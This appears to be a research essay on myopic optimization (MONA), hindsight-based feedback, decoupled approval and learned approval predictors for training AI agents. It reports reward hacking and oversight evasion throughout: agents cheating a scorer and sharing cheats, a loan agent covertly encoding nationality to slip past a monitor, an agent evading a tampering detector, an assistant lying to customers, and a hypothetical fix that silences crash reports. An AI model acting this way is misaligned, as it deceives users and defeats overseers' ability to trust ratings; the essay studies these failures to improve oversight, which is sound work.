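| Behaviour | When it pays | Effect of one-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a bug to pass a test immediately | In the same step | None, unless the overseer gives it a low rating |
| Extracting a solution to submit later | At submission | No credit for the extraction, but the submission can still earn reward |
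| Covering tracks | When nobody discovers the cheating | No credit for avoiding later penalties, but altered records could still mislead the present rating |
| Sharing a cheat with other agents | When they use it | No credit for their later success |
| Studying the scorer for days | When it accepts a cheat | No credit for the early work, unless the overseer approves of it |

The table shows what training would reward, which may not be what caused these incidents. The agents were taking tests, so a one-step objective could have helped only by changing what they had learned beforehand. If training that rewarded the results of whole attempts had taught them to raise the final score by any means, a one-step objective might have prevented some of the cheating. The tendency might have remained if it came from pretraining or from a broader drive to finish tasks. The Decoder reports that METR wants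 AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

The agents spent days working on the scorer, which fits Ngo's expectation that an agent would tamper on purpose rather than by luck. This doesn't show whether rewards for smaller cheats had taught them to try. The message board is also a problem for context swapping, which assumes the copies of the environment don't affect one another. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but one agent's posts could still help the others later.

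## Judging an action before or after its results are seen

MONA's protection fails if the overseer rates a plan's first step after seeing how the plan turns out, because that step then gets credit for the outcome at any discount factor.

### What a trainer has already seen

In interactive reinforcement learning, trainers usually rated actions they had just watched. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's feedback at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their TurtleBot acted every 33 milliseconds, so it carried out roughly 6 to 24 more commands before the feedback arrived. A trainer who rewarded a turn might have predicted that it would bring the ball into view, or just seen the ball appear. When the trainer gave +4 for a whole performance, and a long eligibility trace spread it over everything the robot had done, the trainer was rewarding an outcome and needed hardly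 any foresight.

In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues require approval to be based on a prediction of what an action will lead to, without observing the outcome. The immediate part of the reward can still depend on the state that the action directly produces, such as whether a box has just fallen into the hole, but approval has to account for everything after that in advance.

Whether the trainer judges an action before or after seeing its results matters little for a robot in a maze, because nothing the robot does in half a second can mislead the trainer. It matters more for a language-model agent, which can run a program or send a message in a single turn.

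### One submission, three ratings

Suppose an agent has to stop a web shop's payment page from crashing. It can submit a plain fix that prevents most crashes, or the same fix with an extra line that stops the software from reporting the rest. The overseer rates the submission once, from 0 to 1, and training uses γ = 0. The ratings below are made up:

| When she rates it | What she goes by | Plain fix | Fix that also silences reports |
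|---|---|---|---|
| Before it runs | The code and the agent's explanation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| After the tests | The code and the test results | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A month later | The number of reported crashes | 0.6 | 1.0 |

An overseer who rates the code before it runs sees no reason for the extra line and gives the agent a slightly lower rating. The agent can raise its rating by writing good code or by writing a reassuring explanation that hides a fault. Events next month affect the rating only to the extent that the overseer foresees them.

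Test results help the overseer catch faults that she missed when reading the code. They also give the agent a reason to pass the tests by any means, such as recognizing the test inputs. If an earlier step weakened the tests, though, training would not reward that step for the pass, as in MONA's coding experiment.

If the rater waits a month and judges by the count of reported crashes, the fix that hides crashes gets the higher rating. Training is still nominally one-step, but the rating now depends on a month of results, so the agent can gain from anything that lowers the count, including its own later actions. A submission that left a back door for editing the count the following week would also score well.

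An overseer who investigated carefully after a month might discover the missing reports. Waiting helps her as long as the agent cannot change the evidence she will look at.

### Letting a frozen model finish

An overseer could get some of the benefit of seeing results by having a different model finish the task, so that the agent can't cooperate with its own later steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in their loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which accepted or rejected the application, and used the score for that decision as the approval in place of a monitor's rating. They still trained each step only on its own reward.

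Swapping an applicant's nationality again changed the agent's decisions, because the agent had learned to covertly convey nationality through the tone of the summary, as it had in ordinary training.

This was rewarded because decisions that matched nationality scored higher than decisions based on income and expenses. The rollout, which ran the episode to its end, passed that difference back to the summary as approval. The frozen model needed no training for this to work, since it already reacted to a pessimistic summary.

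The loan experiment scored decisions against labels that favoured Welsh applicants, so it does not show that every rollout is unsafe. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers also based approval on how a fixed policy would finish the task, but they scored that policy by the *intended* reward, and the agent behaved as intended. The loan result therefore counts most strongly against combining rollouts with a score that the designers cannot fully trust, but the researchers propose MONA for settings with just such a score.

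### Six ways of building approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at a rating | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action | The agent misses good plans that she could not carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does | The action may only look useful |
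| She relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high score without saying that it comes from a hack |
| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she gets | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack without noticing |
| She lets the agent finish in a simulator and rates the results | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
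| She lets the agent finish in reality and calculates credit as ordinary reinforcement learning would | The same things as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They classify the approval in their main experiments as an example of the second way. The frozen model in the loan task is an example of the fourth, with the model replacing the overseer.

The prediction market shows that an overseer can reward a hack even without observing the results. Traders betting on the loan agent's score might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and bid the price up. They would be predicting the score honestly, but the score is flawed, so the overseer would see a high price, approve the summary, and unknowingly reward the hack.

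An advantage of the fifth way over ordinary training in the real world is that the agent can't learn hacks that depend on details missing from the simulator. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a developer could then just use ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator. They leave comparing all six ways in a realistic setting to future work.

The safer ways of judging an action can be slow. An overseer could spend weeks researching one action before rating it, as long as training can wait. She could also ask the agent to explain the action first. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it makes single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent gets a chance to persuade her.

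### The case for hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite in *RLHS*, that raters see more of what follows an action. They argue that feedback based on predicted results is weak because the AI's output can influence the prediction. If a shopping assistant falsely tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, she expects to enjoy it and rates the assistant highly, and training on that rating rewards the lie.

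Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the assistant. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, and a language model used as a *world model* then generates the result of the purchase. The world model's prompt does not include the conversation, so the assistant can influence what the customer buys, but its claims cannot change the result of that purchase.

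In the main setting, the assistant can see three products with eight features each, but the customer can't. Her utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that lacks the feature she needs. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both rater and world model, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

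With the PPO algorithm and immediate ratings, the smaller Llama-2-7B assistant reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own weaker model supplied the outcomes, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate.

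Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of another assistant, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person had a requirement for a product, questioned one version, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the assistant before buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and again afterward. Buyers could then return the product.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
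|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so people could not tell during the conversation which assistant was misleading them. This is good evidence that foresight can fail even on a question as simple as whether a television has a certain feature. However, the people in this study only evaluated the assistants, and the ratings used for training came from language models.

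Liang and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for looking further ahead. If raters see the first N steps after the interaction, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls from 9 at N = 0 to about 0.05 at N = 50. More hindsight is therefore better in their analysis, while more dependence on outcomes is generally less safe in MONA's. Their result assumes that the rater values correctly whatever she sees, and MONA's designers worry that she will not.

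Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a customer is single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not claim to prevent. They cite their loan experiment as a case where hindsight causes multi-step hacking. For future systems more capable than people, they think it is safer to keep outcomes out of the ratings and use other methods against single-step hacking, such as giving overseers better help.

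In both experiments, an agent writes text, a model acts on it, and the result determines the agent's reward. The shop rewards the assistant for getting a customer to buy a suitable product, as she wants to do, while the loan task rewards the agent for getting a frozen model to favour one nationality, which nobody wants. Hindsight corrected false claims in the shop because the outcome exposed them, but it couldn't correct an outcome score that was itself wrong.

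The simulated outcome is also easier to protect in a shop, because the products stay the same whatever the assistant says. But the agent that fixes the payment page changes the software itself. A simulator would have to include the line of code that silences crash reports, and could then show the overseer a month with no reported crashes.

### Rating an action that the agent did not take

An action can also corrupt its own rating within a single step. If pressing a button adds ten points to the agent's next rating, and the rating arrives after the press, a myopic agent learns to press the button. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the agent choose two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query. Training uses the rating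 only to make the query more or less likely.

For example, the overseer might give 1 for working and 0 for pressing the button, and the agent might choose each half the time. If she rates the action it has just taken, working gets 1 and pressing gets 10. With a separate query, the button adds ten points to half of the ratings for each action:

| Query | Rating if the agent worked | Rating if it pressed the button | Average |
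|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Pressing | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Working still earns one point more. Uesato and colleagues prove that, if tampering adds the same amount whatever the query, the average policy-gradient update is the same as without tampering. The extra points only make learning noisier.

They tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The program stored each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. They counted an episode as tampering if the agent ever received a rating more than 10 away from the true one.

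| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent trained on rewards it could not touch also moved the blocks far enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. Uesato and colleagues present the one-step approval agents as a direct application of TAMER's approach, so the experiment is a rare test of such agents in a world where they can tamper with their feedback. These agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples but did not seek them out, as expected from one-step training. The horizon alone does not explain the drop from 78%, because the ordinary agent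 learned from rewards and the one-step agents from approval. A program trained on the true rewards supplied that approval, so the experiment does not show how well a person could supply it.

The researchers also tried penalizing the ordinary agent when a detector flagged tampering. The agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and tampered in 84% of episodes.

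Decoupling makes the overseer's task harder because she has to imagine what the queried action would have done, whereas a TAMER trainer watches the action she rates. The proof fails for an action that raises its own rating in particular. For example, sending the overseer an essay in favour of sending essays may raise her rating of that action and no other. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling would still help if the agent rarely chose such actions, but they have not proved it.

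### An overseer who learns from experience

An overseer who always rates actions in advance will probably still find out later how some of them went. People often judge a plan by whether similar plans have worked, without fully understanding why. The overseer's ratings would then be predictions shaped by past outcomes.

For the payment page, she might start with the ratings she gave before the code ran, 0.8 for the plain fix and 0.7 for the one that silences reports. A month after each submission, she sees the crash count, by which she would rate plain fixes 0.6 and silent ones 1.0. If she moves her rating a tenth of the way towards each result, the ratings are almost level after two results for each kind of fix. After three, she rates the silent fix higher, at 0.78 against 0.75, and one-step training starts to favour it.

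Results influence her ratings more slowly this way than if she waited a month before every rating, and she has time to ask why the silent fixes seem to work so well. If she never learned any results, her ratings would not drift, but she also would not find out which of her predictions were wrong. She could try to learn only from results that the agent cannot alter, such as failed payments recorded by customers' banks, but she would first have to know which results those are.

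## From live trainers to learned predictors of approval

A TAMER agent acts on a model of its trainer, who keeps watching and corrects the model whenever the agent does something she dislikes. Later researchers kept the model but dropped the constant supervision, since nobody can watch an agent throughout a long training run. The model then becomes an *approval predictor*, which estimates the rating an overseer would have given a particular action in particular circumstances. Christiano's Arthur needs one too, because Hugh reviews only a sample of its actions.

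MONA requires that approval not depend on the observed consequences of an action. A predictor can violate this requirement by taking those consequences as input or, less visibly, by learning from ratings that people gave after seeing the consequences.

### Bowling from the screen

The first TAMER agents relied on features a programmer had chosen by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network that works from screen images, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The network takes the last two screen images (51,200 numbers) and predicts the feedback for each of four actions: up, down, bowl and do nothing.

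Fifteen minutes of key presses are not enough to train a network of this size from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues first trained most of it without a trainer, to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. They then froze that part, so the feedback trained only a few small layers on top. The program also stored every key press with the actions it might refer to and learned from this store every 10 steps, while trainers pressed a key only about every 25 steps.

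Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six agents beat their trainers and the other three matched them. The original TAMER, with its linear model, learned nothing useful from the same images. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning does badly at this game even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game rarely gives rewards.

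This is weak evidence that a person's foresight can take a one-step agent beyond her own ability, because the trainers were largely grading results. They tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, and pressed a key two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues spread each press over the actions from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, which worked better than a distribution that favoured shorter delays. At about 20 steps a second, this window covers about 76 steps. TAMER would divide one press among them, whereas Deep TAMER moves each step's prediction towards the full value of the press. A throw therefore gets credit for pins that fall three seconds later, even though the agent's γ is 0.

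The experiment shows that people can train an agent to play a game they play badly themselves, as long as they can see how many pins each throw knocks down. It does not show whether they could have rated a throw before the ball reached the pins.

### Replaying old praise

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to work from images in a similar way. The agent moved around a square room in the video game Minecraft, with a gold block in the middle. One task was to walk to the block, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room.

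Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed, and it stopped often on its way around the room. In some runs Deep TAMER forgot what it had learned and never recovered, while Deep COACH usually recovered after a few updates. The evidence is limited because two of the paper's authors did all the training and ran only three to five trials of each method.

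Their feedback shows how a live trainer adjusts to the agent's behavior. When teaching the agent to reach the block, they mostly punished mistakes at first and needed to give relatively little praise. As the agent improved, they gave less feedback of either kind. In the patrol task, they gave more feedback when the agent began to cut across the room again, and almost none once it was walking properly.

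Deep COACH still relies on a live trainer, but it stores her signals and learns from them repeatedly. Suppose she praises an action when the agent's policy gives it a probability of 40%, and that probability later rises to 80%. When Deep COACH replays the praise, it doubles the weight of the update to correct for the change in the policy. The praise stays at +1, although a trainer watching the agent now might say nothing. Arumugam and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a term that keeps the action probabilities fairly even, so that a few new signals can still change what the agent does.

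### The trainer leaves after ten minutes

In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a person rates the agent at first, and then a model trained to predict those ratings takes over. The researchers recruited 50 people with no training in the algorithms or the tasks, whereas most earlier studies had used fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. Participants rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a window. They trained agents to play a version of Bowling, find treasure in a maze, and catch an opponent in a game of hide-and-seek.

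In GUIDE, a second network learned to predict a person's ratings from the screen and the agent's action while she was rating the agent. After ten minutes, the network's predictions replaced her ratings, and training continued for another ten minutes. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat an adapted version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

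The comparison with Deep TAMER is hard to interpret, because GUIDE also learned from the game's own rewards. The researchers checked the model that imitated the trainer only by eye, plotting its predictions for runs it had not seen. They also found that people who did better on tests of skills such as mental rotation trained better agents. (They give the correlation as 7.522, which must be a mistake, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.)

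GUIDE is not myopic. It adds the rating to the game's reward at each step and maximizes the discounted total over time, with γ = 0.99. In Knox and Stone's maze, a discount factor that high often led the robot into positive circuits. GUIDE's games probably prevented such circuits. Both maze games subtract 1 point at every step, and a rating cannot exceed 1, so no loop can yield a positive total reward. Bowling always ends after ten rolls, so an agent cannot prolong it to collect more positive ratings.

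### One answer for every occasion

The network that replaces the trainer in GUIDE takes in a situation and an action, so it can only give one rating to each pair. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used the same 50 people's feedback to check whether trainers were that consistent. The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical clips that were at least 100 steps apart. This inconsistency was clearer in the maze games than in Bowling. Ji and Chen suspect that trainers reward an agent for exploring at first, and later expect it to head for the target.

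If a trainer rates wandering 0.6 early on and −0.4 later, a model that minimizes squared error predicts the average, 0.1, a rating she never gave. If she were still training the agent, she would give −0.4, but after she leaves, the agent keeps receiving 0.1 from the model when it wanders.

Ji and Chen address this inconsistency by comparing ratings only with others from the same five-second window, when the person's standards have probably not had time to change. Ten ratings in a window yield 45 pairs. They count a pair as a tie if the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, then fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. The agents did worse without the five-second limit, which suggests that the inconsistency was at least partly drift rather than noise.

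For the 15 trainers with the best test scores, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. For all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, because some people's feedback was too noisy. A second version lets the 50 separate reward models vote on each pair and trains a new model on the results. It did best overall, and in the maze games it even beat rewards that experts had designed. (Ji and Chen say that each person gave 5 minutes of feedback on Bowling, where Zhang and colleagues say 10.)

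Voting removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people make. If a clumsy search looks purposeful to nearly everyone, the vote will favour it more consistently than any single trainer would. The trainers also gave all of this feedback just after watching the agent act. Zhang and colleagues shifted each rating back by one or two seconds to match it to the right action, so the trainers had usually seen what happened next. Neither predictor therefore strictly meets MONA's condition.

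### Scoring the steps of a solution

Mathematics is convenient for studying predictors for language models because a program can check the final answer and a written solution divides naturally into steps. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) distinguish *outcome reward models*, which score a finished solution, from *process reward models*, which score each step. The table also includes a language model that applies written criteria.

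| Predictor | What goes in | What comes out | Source of the ratings | Independent of outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | The problem and the finished solution | The chance that the answer is correct | A program that checks answers | No |
| Step model with human labels | The problem, the steps so far and the new step | How sound the step is | People who judge the step | Yes, if they ignore where it led |
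| Step model with automatic labels | The same | The chance of reaching a correct answer from here | Trial completions and a program that checks their answers | No |
| Progress model | The same | How much the step changed another model's chance of success | Trial completions by that other model | No |
| Language-model judge | Written criteria, the task and the action | A score | The judge's general training and the criteria | Yes, if it sees no results |

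*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and others, 2023) used human labels for each step of a solution, but Setlur and colleagues consider such labels too expensive to collect at scale. The usual automatic method has a model finish the solution several times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step's label is 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues rule out several methods of this kind for MONA, including *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and others, 2024). These methods closely resemble the use of the frozen model in the loan experiment, where a summary's approval depended on the decision it led that model to make.

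Once trained, a step model can score a step without knowing how the attempt ends, so the agent can't raise that score by changing what happens later. But the model has learned which kinds of steps came before success in its training data. If some of those successes were hacks, it will score their first steps highly.

Human labels avoid this problem only if people judge each step on its merits, and the labels do not shorten the optimization horizon. Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers who use step-level ratings often still pass rewards back through the whole attempt. The agent then learns a process that looks good and earns a high final reward, and that process could include a multi-step hack.

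### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step model should measure progress, the change in the chance of success. Suppose one step lowers the chance for a half-finished solution from 0.55 to 0.50, and another step raises it for a second solution from 0.25 to 0.45. A model that scores the chance of success ranks the first step higher, although that step made success less likely. The steps' progress scores are −0.05 and +0.20.

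In symbols, the progress made by step a from state s is

A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s)

This is an advantage, like the one COACH assumes, except that μ is a separate model from the agent being trained. This model, called the *prover*, tries to finish the solution. If the agent served as its own prover, the extra reward would add nothing, because ordinary training on final answers already uses the agent's own advantages.

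The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. If it always fails, every step makes zero progress, and the same is true if it always succeeds. Setlur and colleagues often use a prover that makes K attempts and keeps the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the prover can recognize a correct answer, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose that p, the prover's chance of success on a single attempt, is 0.1 after a bad step and 0.3 after a good one, a gap of 0.2. With four attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.34 after the bad step and 0.76 after the good one, so the gap grows to 0.42. With 32 attempts, the chance is at least 0.96 after either step, and the gap shrinks to 0.03.

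Earlier step models with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2% when used for reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues report gains of more than 6% in accuracy with a fifth to a sixth as much training data. When they used the progress model to choose between partial solutions, accuracy was more than 8% higher than when they used an outcome model to choose between finished ones.

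Their training rule resembles MONA in one respect. It weights each step by

Q_π(s, a) + α A_μ(s, a)

where π is the agent and α sets how much progress counts. The second term credits a step only with its own progress, much as MONA credits it only with its own approval. But the first term is the agent's own chance of eventually getting the right answer, which restores the long horizon, and the progress estimates depend on checked answers too.

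The two designs also differ on what makes a step good. Setlur and colleagues argue against rewarding steps mainly for being correct or relevant, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach the answer. An overseer who approved only of steps that made sense to her would mark many of these down. Progress toward the answer seems the better measure when a program can reliably check that answer, but MONA is meant for tasks without such a check.

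### Judges with written criteria

A language-model judge needs only instructions, not labelled examples of the task. In MONA's coding experiment, the judge rated the agent's tests without seeing the program that the agent wrote afterwards, so the ratings could not depend on that program, as MONA requires. The judge was instructed to work out the right output for each test step by step before giving points, and then to average the points.

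The instructions described the average as a measure of the tests' overall quality, but the criteria covered only whether each test was valid and correct. An agent that writes one easy test ten times gets 1.0. If it writes ten varied tests and makes a mistake in the expected output of one, that test earns only 0.3 points, and the average is

(9 × 1 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.93

Written criteria can therefore favour overly cautious work even when the judge applies them perfectly. The agents trained with MONA did not drift towards trivial tests in that experiment, but this scoring rule gave them a small incentive to write such tests, which they could do in a single step.

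Judges also make mistakes in applying their criteria. The monitor in the loan experiment was supposed to penalize any hint of nationality, but it missed nearly all the hints that the ordinary agent hid in the tone of its summaries.

Training on a judge's ratings can widen the gap between those ratings and what people want. The shopping assistant in *RLHS* earned high immediate ratings while leaving its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The video-editing agent's ratings rose even though it often failed to deliver a video. A single misleading answer is enough to cause the shopping assistant's failure, so a one-step objective would not prevent it.

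### How training finds a predictor's mistakes

A predictor that is right about almost everything an agent does at the start of training can be wrong about almost everything it does by the end. Suppose that 99.9% of an agent's answers are honest, and the predictor correctly scores them 0.8. The other 0.1% contain a flaw that the predictor misses, so it scores them 1.0 when they deserve 0.2.

One standard method, the natural policy gradient, multiplies the odds of a flawed answer at every update by

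exp(α × (1.0 − 0.8))

where α is the step size. With α = 1, the odds grow by 22% each time:

| Updates | Share of flawed answers | Average predicted rating | Average deserved rating | Chance that a random sample of 100 answers includes a flawed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.77 | More than 99% |
| 35 | 52% | 0.90 | 0.49 | Nearly 100% |
| 70 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.20 | Nearly 100% |

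The predictor's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 0.1% because the agent's answers change while the predictor stays fixed. High accuracy on a fixed set of test cases is therefore weak evidence that the predictor will stay accurate during training. As with flattery, a shorter horizon would not help, so MONA with a fixed predictor is still vulnerable to single-step reward hacking.

A live trainer might have stopped this early. She could give the first flawed answer a low rating if she noticed it, or end the session if she saw something she did not understand. A predictor outputs a number for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Developers can add a warning signal, for instance by calling in a person when several predictors disagree, as Ji and Chen's 50 reward models sometimes do. That would not help if all the predictors made the same mistake.

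### Bringing the person back

Developers can recover some of this by having a person periodically rate a fresh sample of the agent's actions and retraining the predictor on those ratings. In the example, a sample of 100 answers would probably miss the flaw at the start. By update 20, a sample would contain about five flawed answers, while the average deserved rating would have fallen only from 0.80 to 0.77. If the person recognizes the flaw and the predictor learns to rate such answers 0.2, the odds of a flawed answer fall by 45% at each update, and after seven more updates flawed answers are back to about 0.1% of all answers.

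Periodic relabelling works well against this kind of hack because training makes the hack common, and so easy to find in a sample. It works less well if a single flawed action could do serious harm, because the person may catch it too late. It does nothing if she also thinks the flawed answer deserves 1.0.

Relabelling is also a form of what Farquhar and colleagues call patching. It therefore depends on people noticing the bad behaviour, finding a correction that does not break the agent, and being able to switch the agent off and replace it before it causes serious damage.

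New ratings can also cause problems. Ji and Chen warn that training can become unstable when the agent and its reward model keep changing in response to each other. If the person's standards have risen since the last round, mixing her old and new ratings also causes the same ranking problem as COACH's policy-dependent feedback. She could avoid this by comparing old and new answers in one sitting. To meet MONA's condition, she would also have to rate the actions without seeing their outcomes, as in Christiano's version with sampled reviews.

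## Task length, step size and the trainer's time

Trainers in interactive reinforcement learning worked for minutes at a time, on behaviour they could understand at a glance. An overseer rating a language-model agent may need minutes to judge a single action, and training may require millions of ratings.

### Minutes of training, hours of work

The table compares the older experiments with MONA's and with the agents of late 2026. For the 2026 agents, the number of turns comes from Zhang's survey and the running time comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes simulated runs of that model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

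| Setting | One step | Steps in a session or attempt | Time | Who rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot with COACH | 33 milliseconds | Up to about 3,600 | Under 2 minutes per behaviour | One expert |
| Maze robot | About 800 milliseconds | At most 300 | At most 4 minutes | People recruited online |
| Deep TAMER on Bowling | About 50 milliseconds | About 18,000 | 15 minutes | One person per agent |
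| MONA's language-model tasks | One written response | 2 | No live session | A frozen model |
| Current language-model agents | One turn | 10 to more than 100 | About 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task | Often a program that checks the result |

The robots and the Bowling agent were each trained entirely in one session. The trainer watched in real time, so a minute of the agent's behaviour took her a minute to watch, and she didn't have to rate every step. In Bowling, one key press for every 25 steps comes to about 720 presses in 15 minutes. Training a language-model agent, by contrast, takes a great many attempts, and reading what the agent did in one attempt can take longer than the attempt itself.

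The TurtleBot took more steps in two minutes than most language-model agents take in an attempt, but each step was a 33-millisecond command that could do very little. A language-model agent can delete a database or email a customer in a single turn. MONA's experiments with language models used these more powerful turns, but never more than two in a row. Its Camera Dropbox episodes ran to 50 moves, but each was as simple as a move in the maze.

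### How long are the tasks now?

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

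The figures for long tasks are less reliable than those for short ones. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 version. Multiplying the human time by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

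Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with results that a program can check, and that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research. OpenAI's figures support him. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of somewhere around two or three hours, far less than a working week. However, staff choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved.

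None of these numbers measures how many actions an overseer would have to rate. A better agent may need fewer actions. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. But developers also give better agents longer tasks.

### The cost of rating every action

A rough calculation needs four assumptions, none of them measured:

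- The task would take a person 16 hours.
- The agent takes one action for each minute of that time.
- The overseer needs ten minutes to review an action.
- Training takes 10,000 episodes.

The agent then takes 960 actions in one episode, and reviewing them takes 160 hours, or four working weeks. Reviewing 10,000 episodes takes 1.6 million hours, which is a year's work for 800 people at 2,000 hours each.

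The total is sensitive to the assumptions, but it stays large. With 64 turns instead of 960 actions, as in Zhang's software engineering example, it falls to about 107,000 hours. If nine in ten actions are routine enough to review in ten seconds, 960 actions take 18.4 hours and the training run takes 184,000. But the overseer would have to know which actions she can skim, and the first moves of a multi-step hack may look routine.

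Developers have several ways to bring the total down. The table keeps the 960 actions and 10,000 episodes, and adds a guess at how long each kind of review would take:

| What the person reviews | Reviews | Time for each | Total hours | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 9,600,000 | 10 minutes | 1,600,000 | Nothing but money and time |
| Every block of 30 actions | 320,000 | 1 hour | 320,000 | Protection against hacks that fit inside a block |
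| Every finished episode | 10,000 | 4 hours | 40,000 | All of MONA's protection, since the episode is one step |
| A random 1% of actions | 96,000 | 10 minutes | 16,000 | Most chances to catch something rare |
| 10,000 actions, to train a learned rater | 10,000 | 10 minutes | About 1,700 | Ratings that stay right once training starts to exploit the rater's mistakes |

Larger blocks save only some of the overseer's time, because the overseer still has to read everything. Sampling saves much more and keeps the horizon short. If the program picks actions at random and trains only on those, the average direction of learning stays the same, though each episode teaches the agent less. Sampling can miss rare harms, however. If one episode in a thousand contained one disastrous action, there would be ten such actions in the whole run, and a 1% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including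 any of them.

Ten minutes may also be too little time to review an action picked at random, because a person who starts at action 700 has to work out what the agent was doing, which she would already know if she had read the episode from the beginning. If each action takes half an hour to review, the 1% sample would take 48,000 hours. She could instead review 100 whole episodes in 16,000 hours and keep the context, but she would see nothing of the other 9,900 attempts at the task.

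### Where should a step end?

Most tasks come with a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server. Farquhar and colleagues put two limits on its size. The overseer must be able to evaluate the whole step accurately, and the step must be safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. These limits might allow a weak agent to take long steps. Farquhar and colleagues think they could be very tight for an agent far more capable than people, but don't claim to know how tight.

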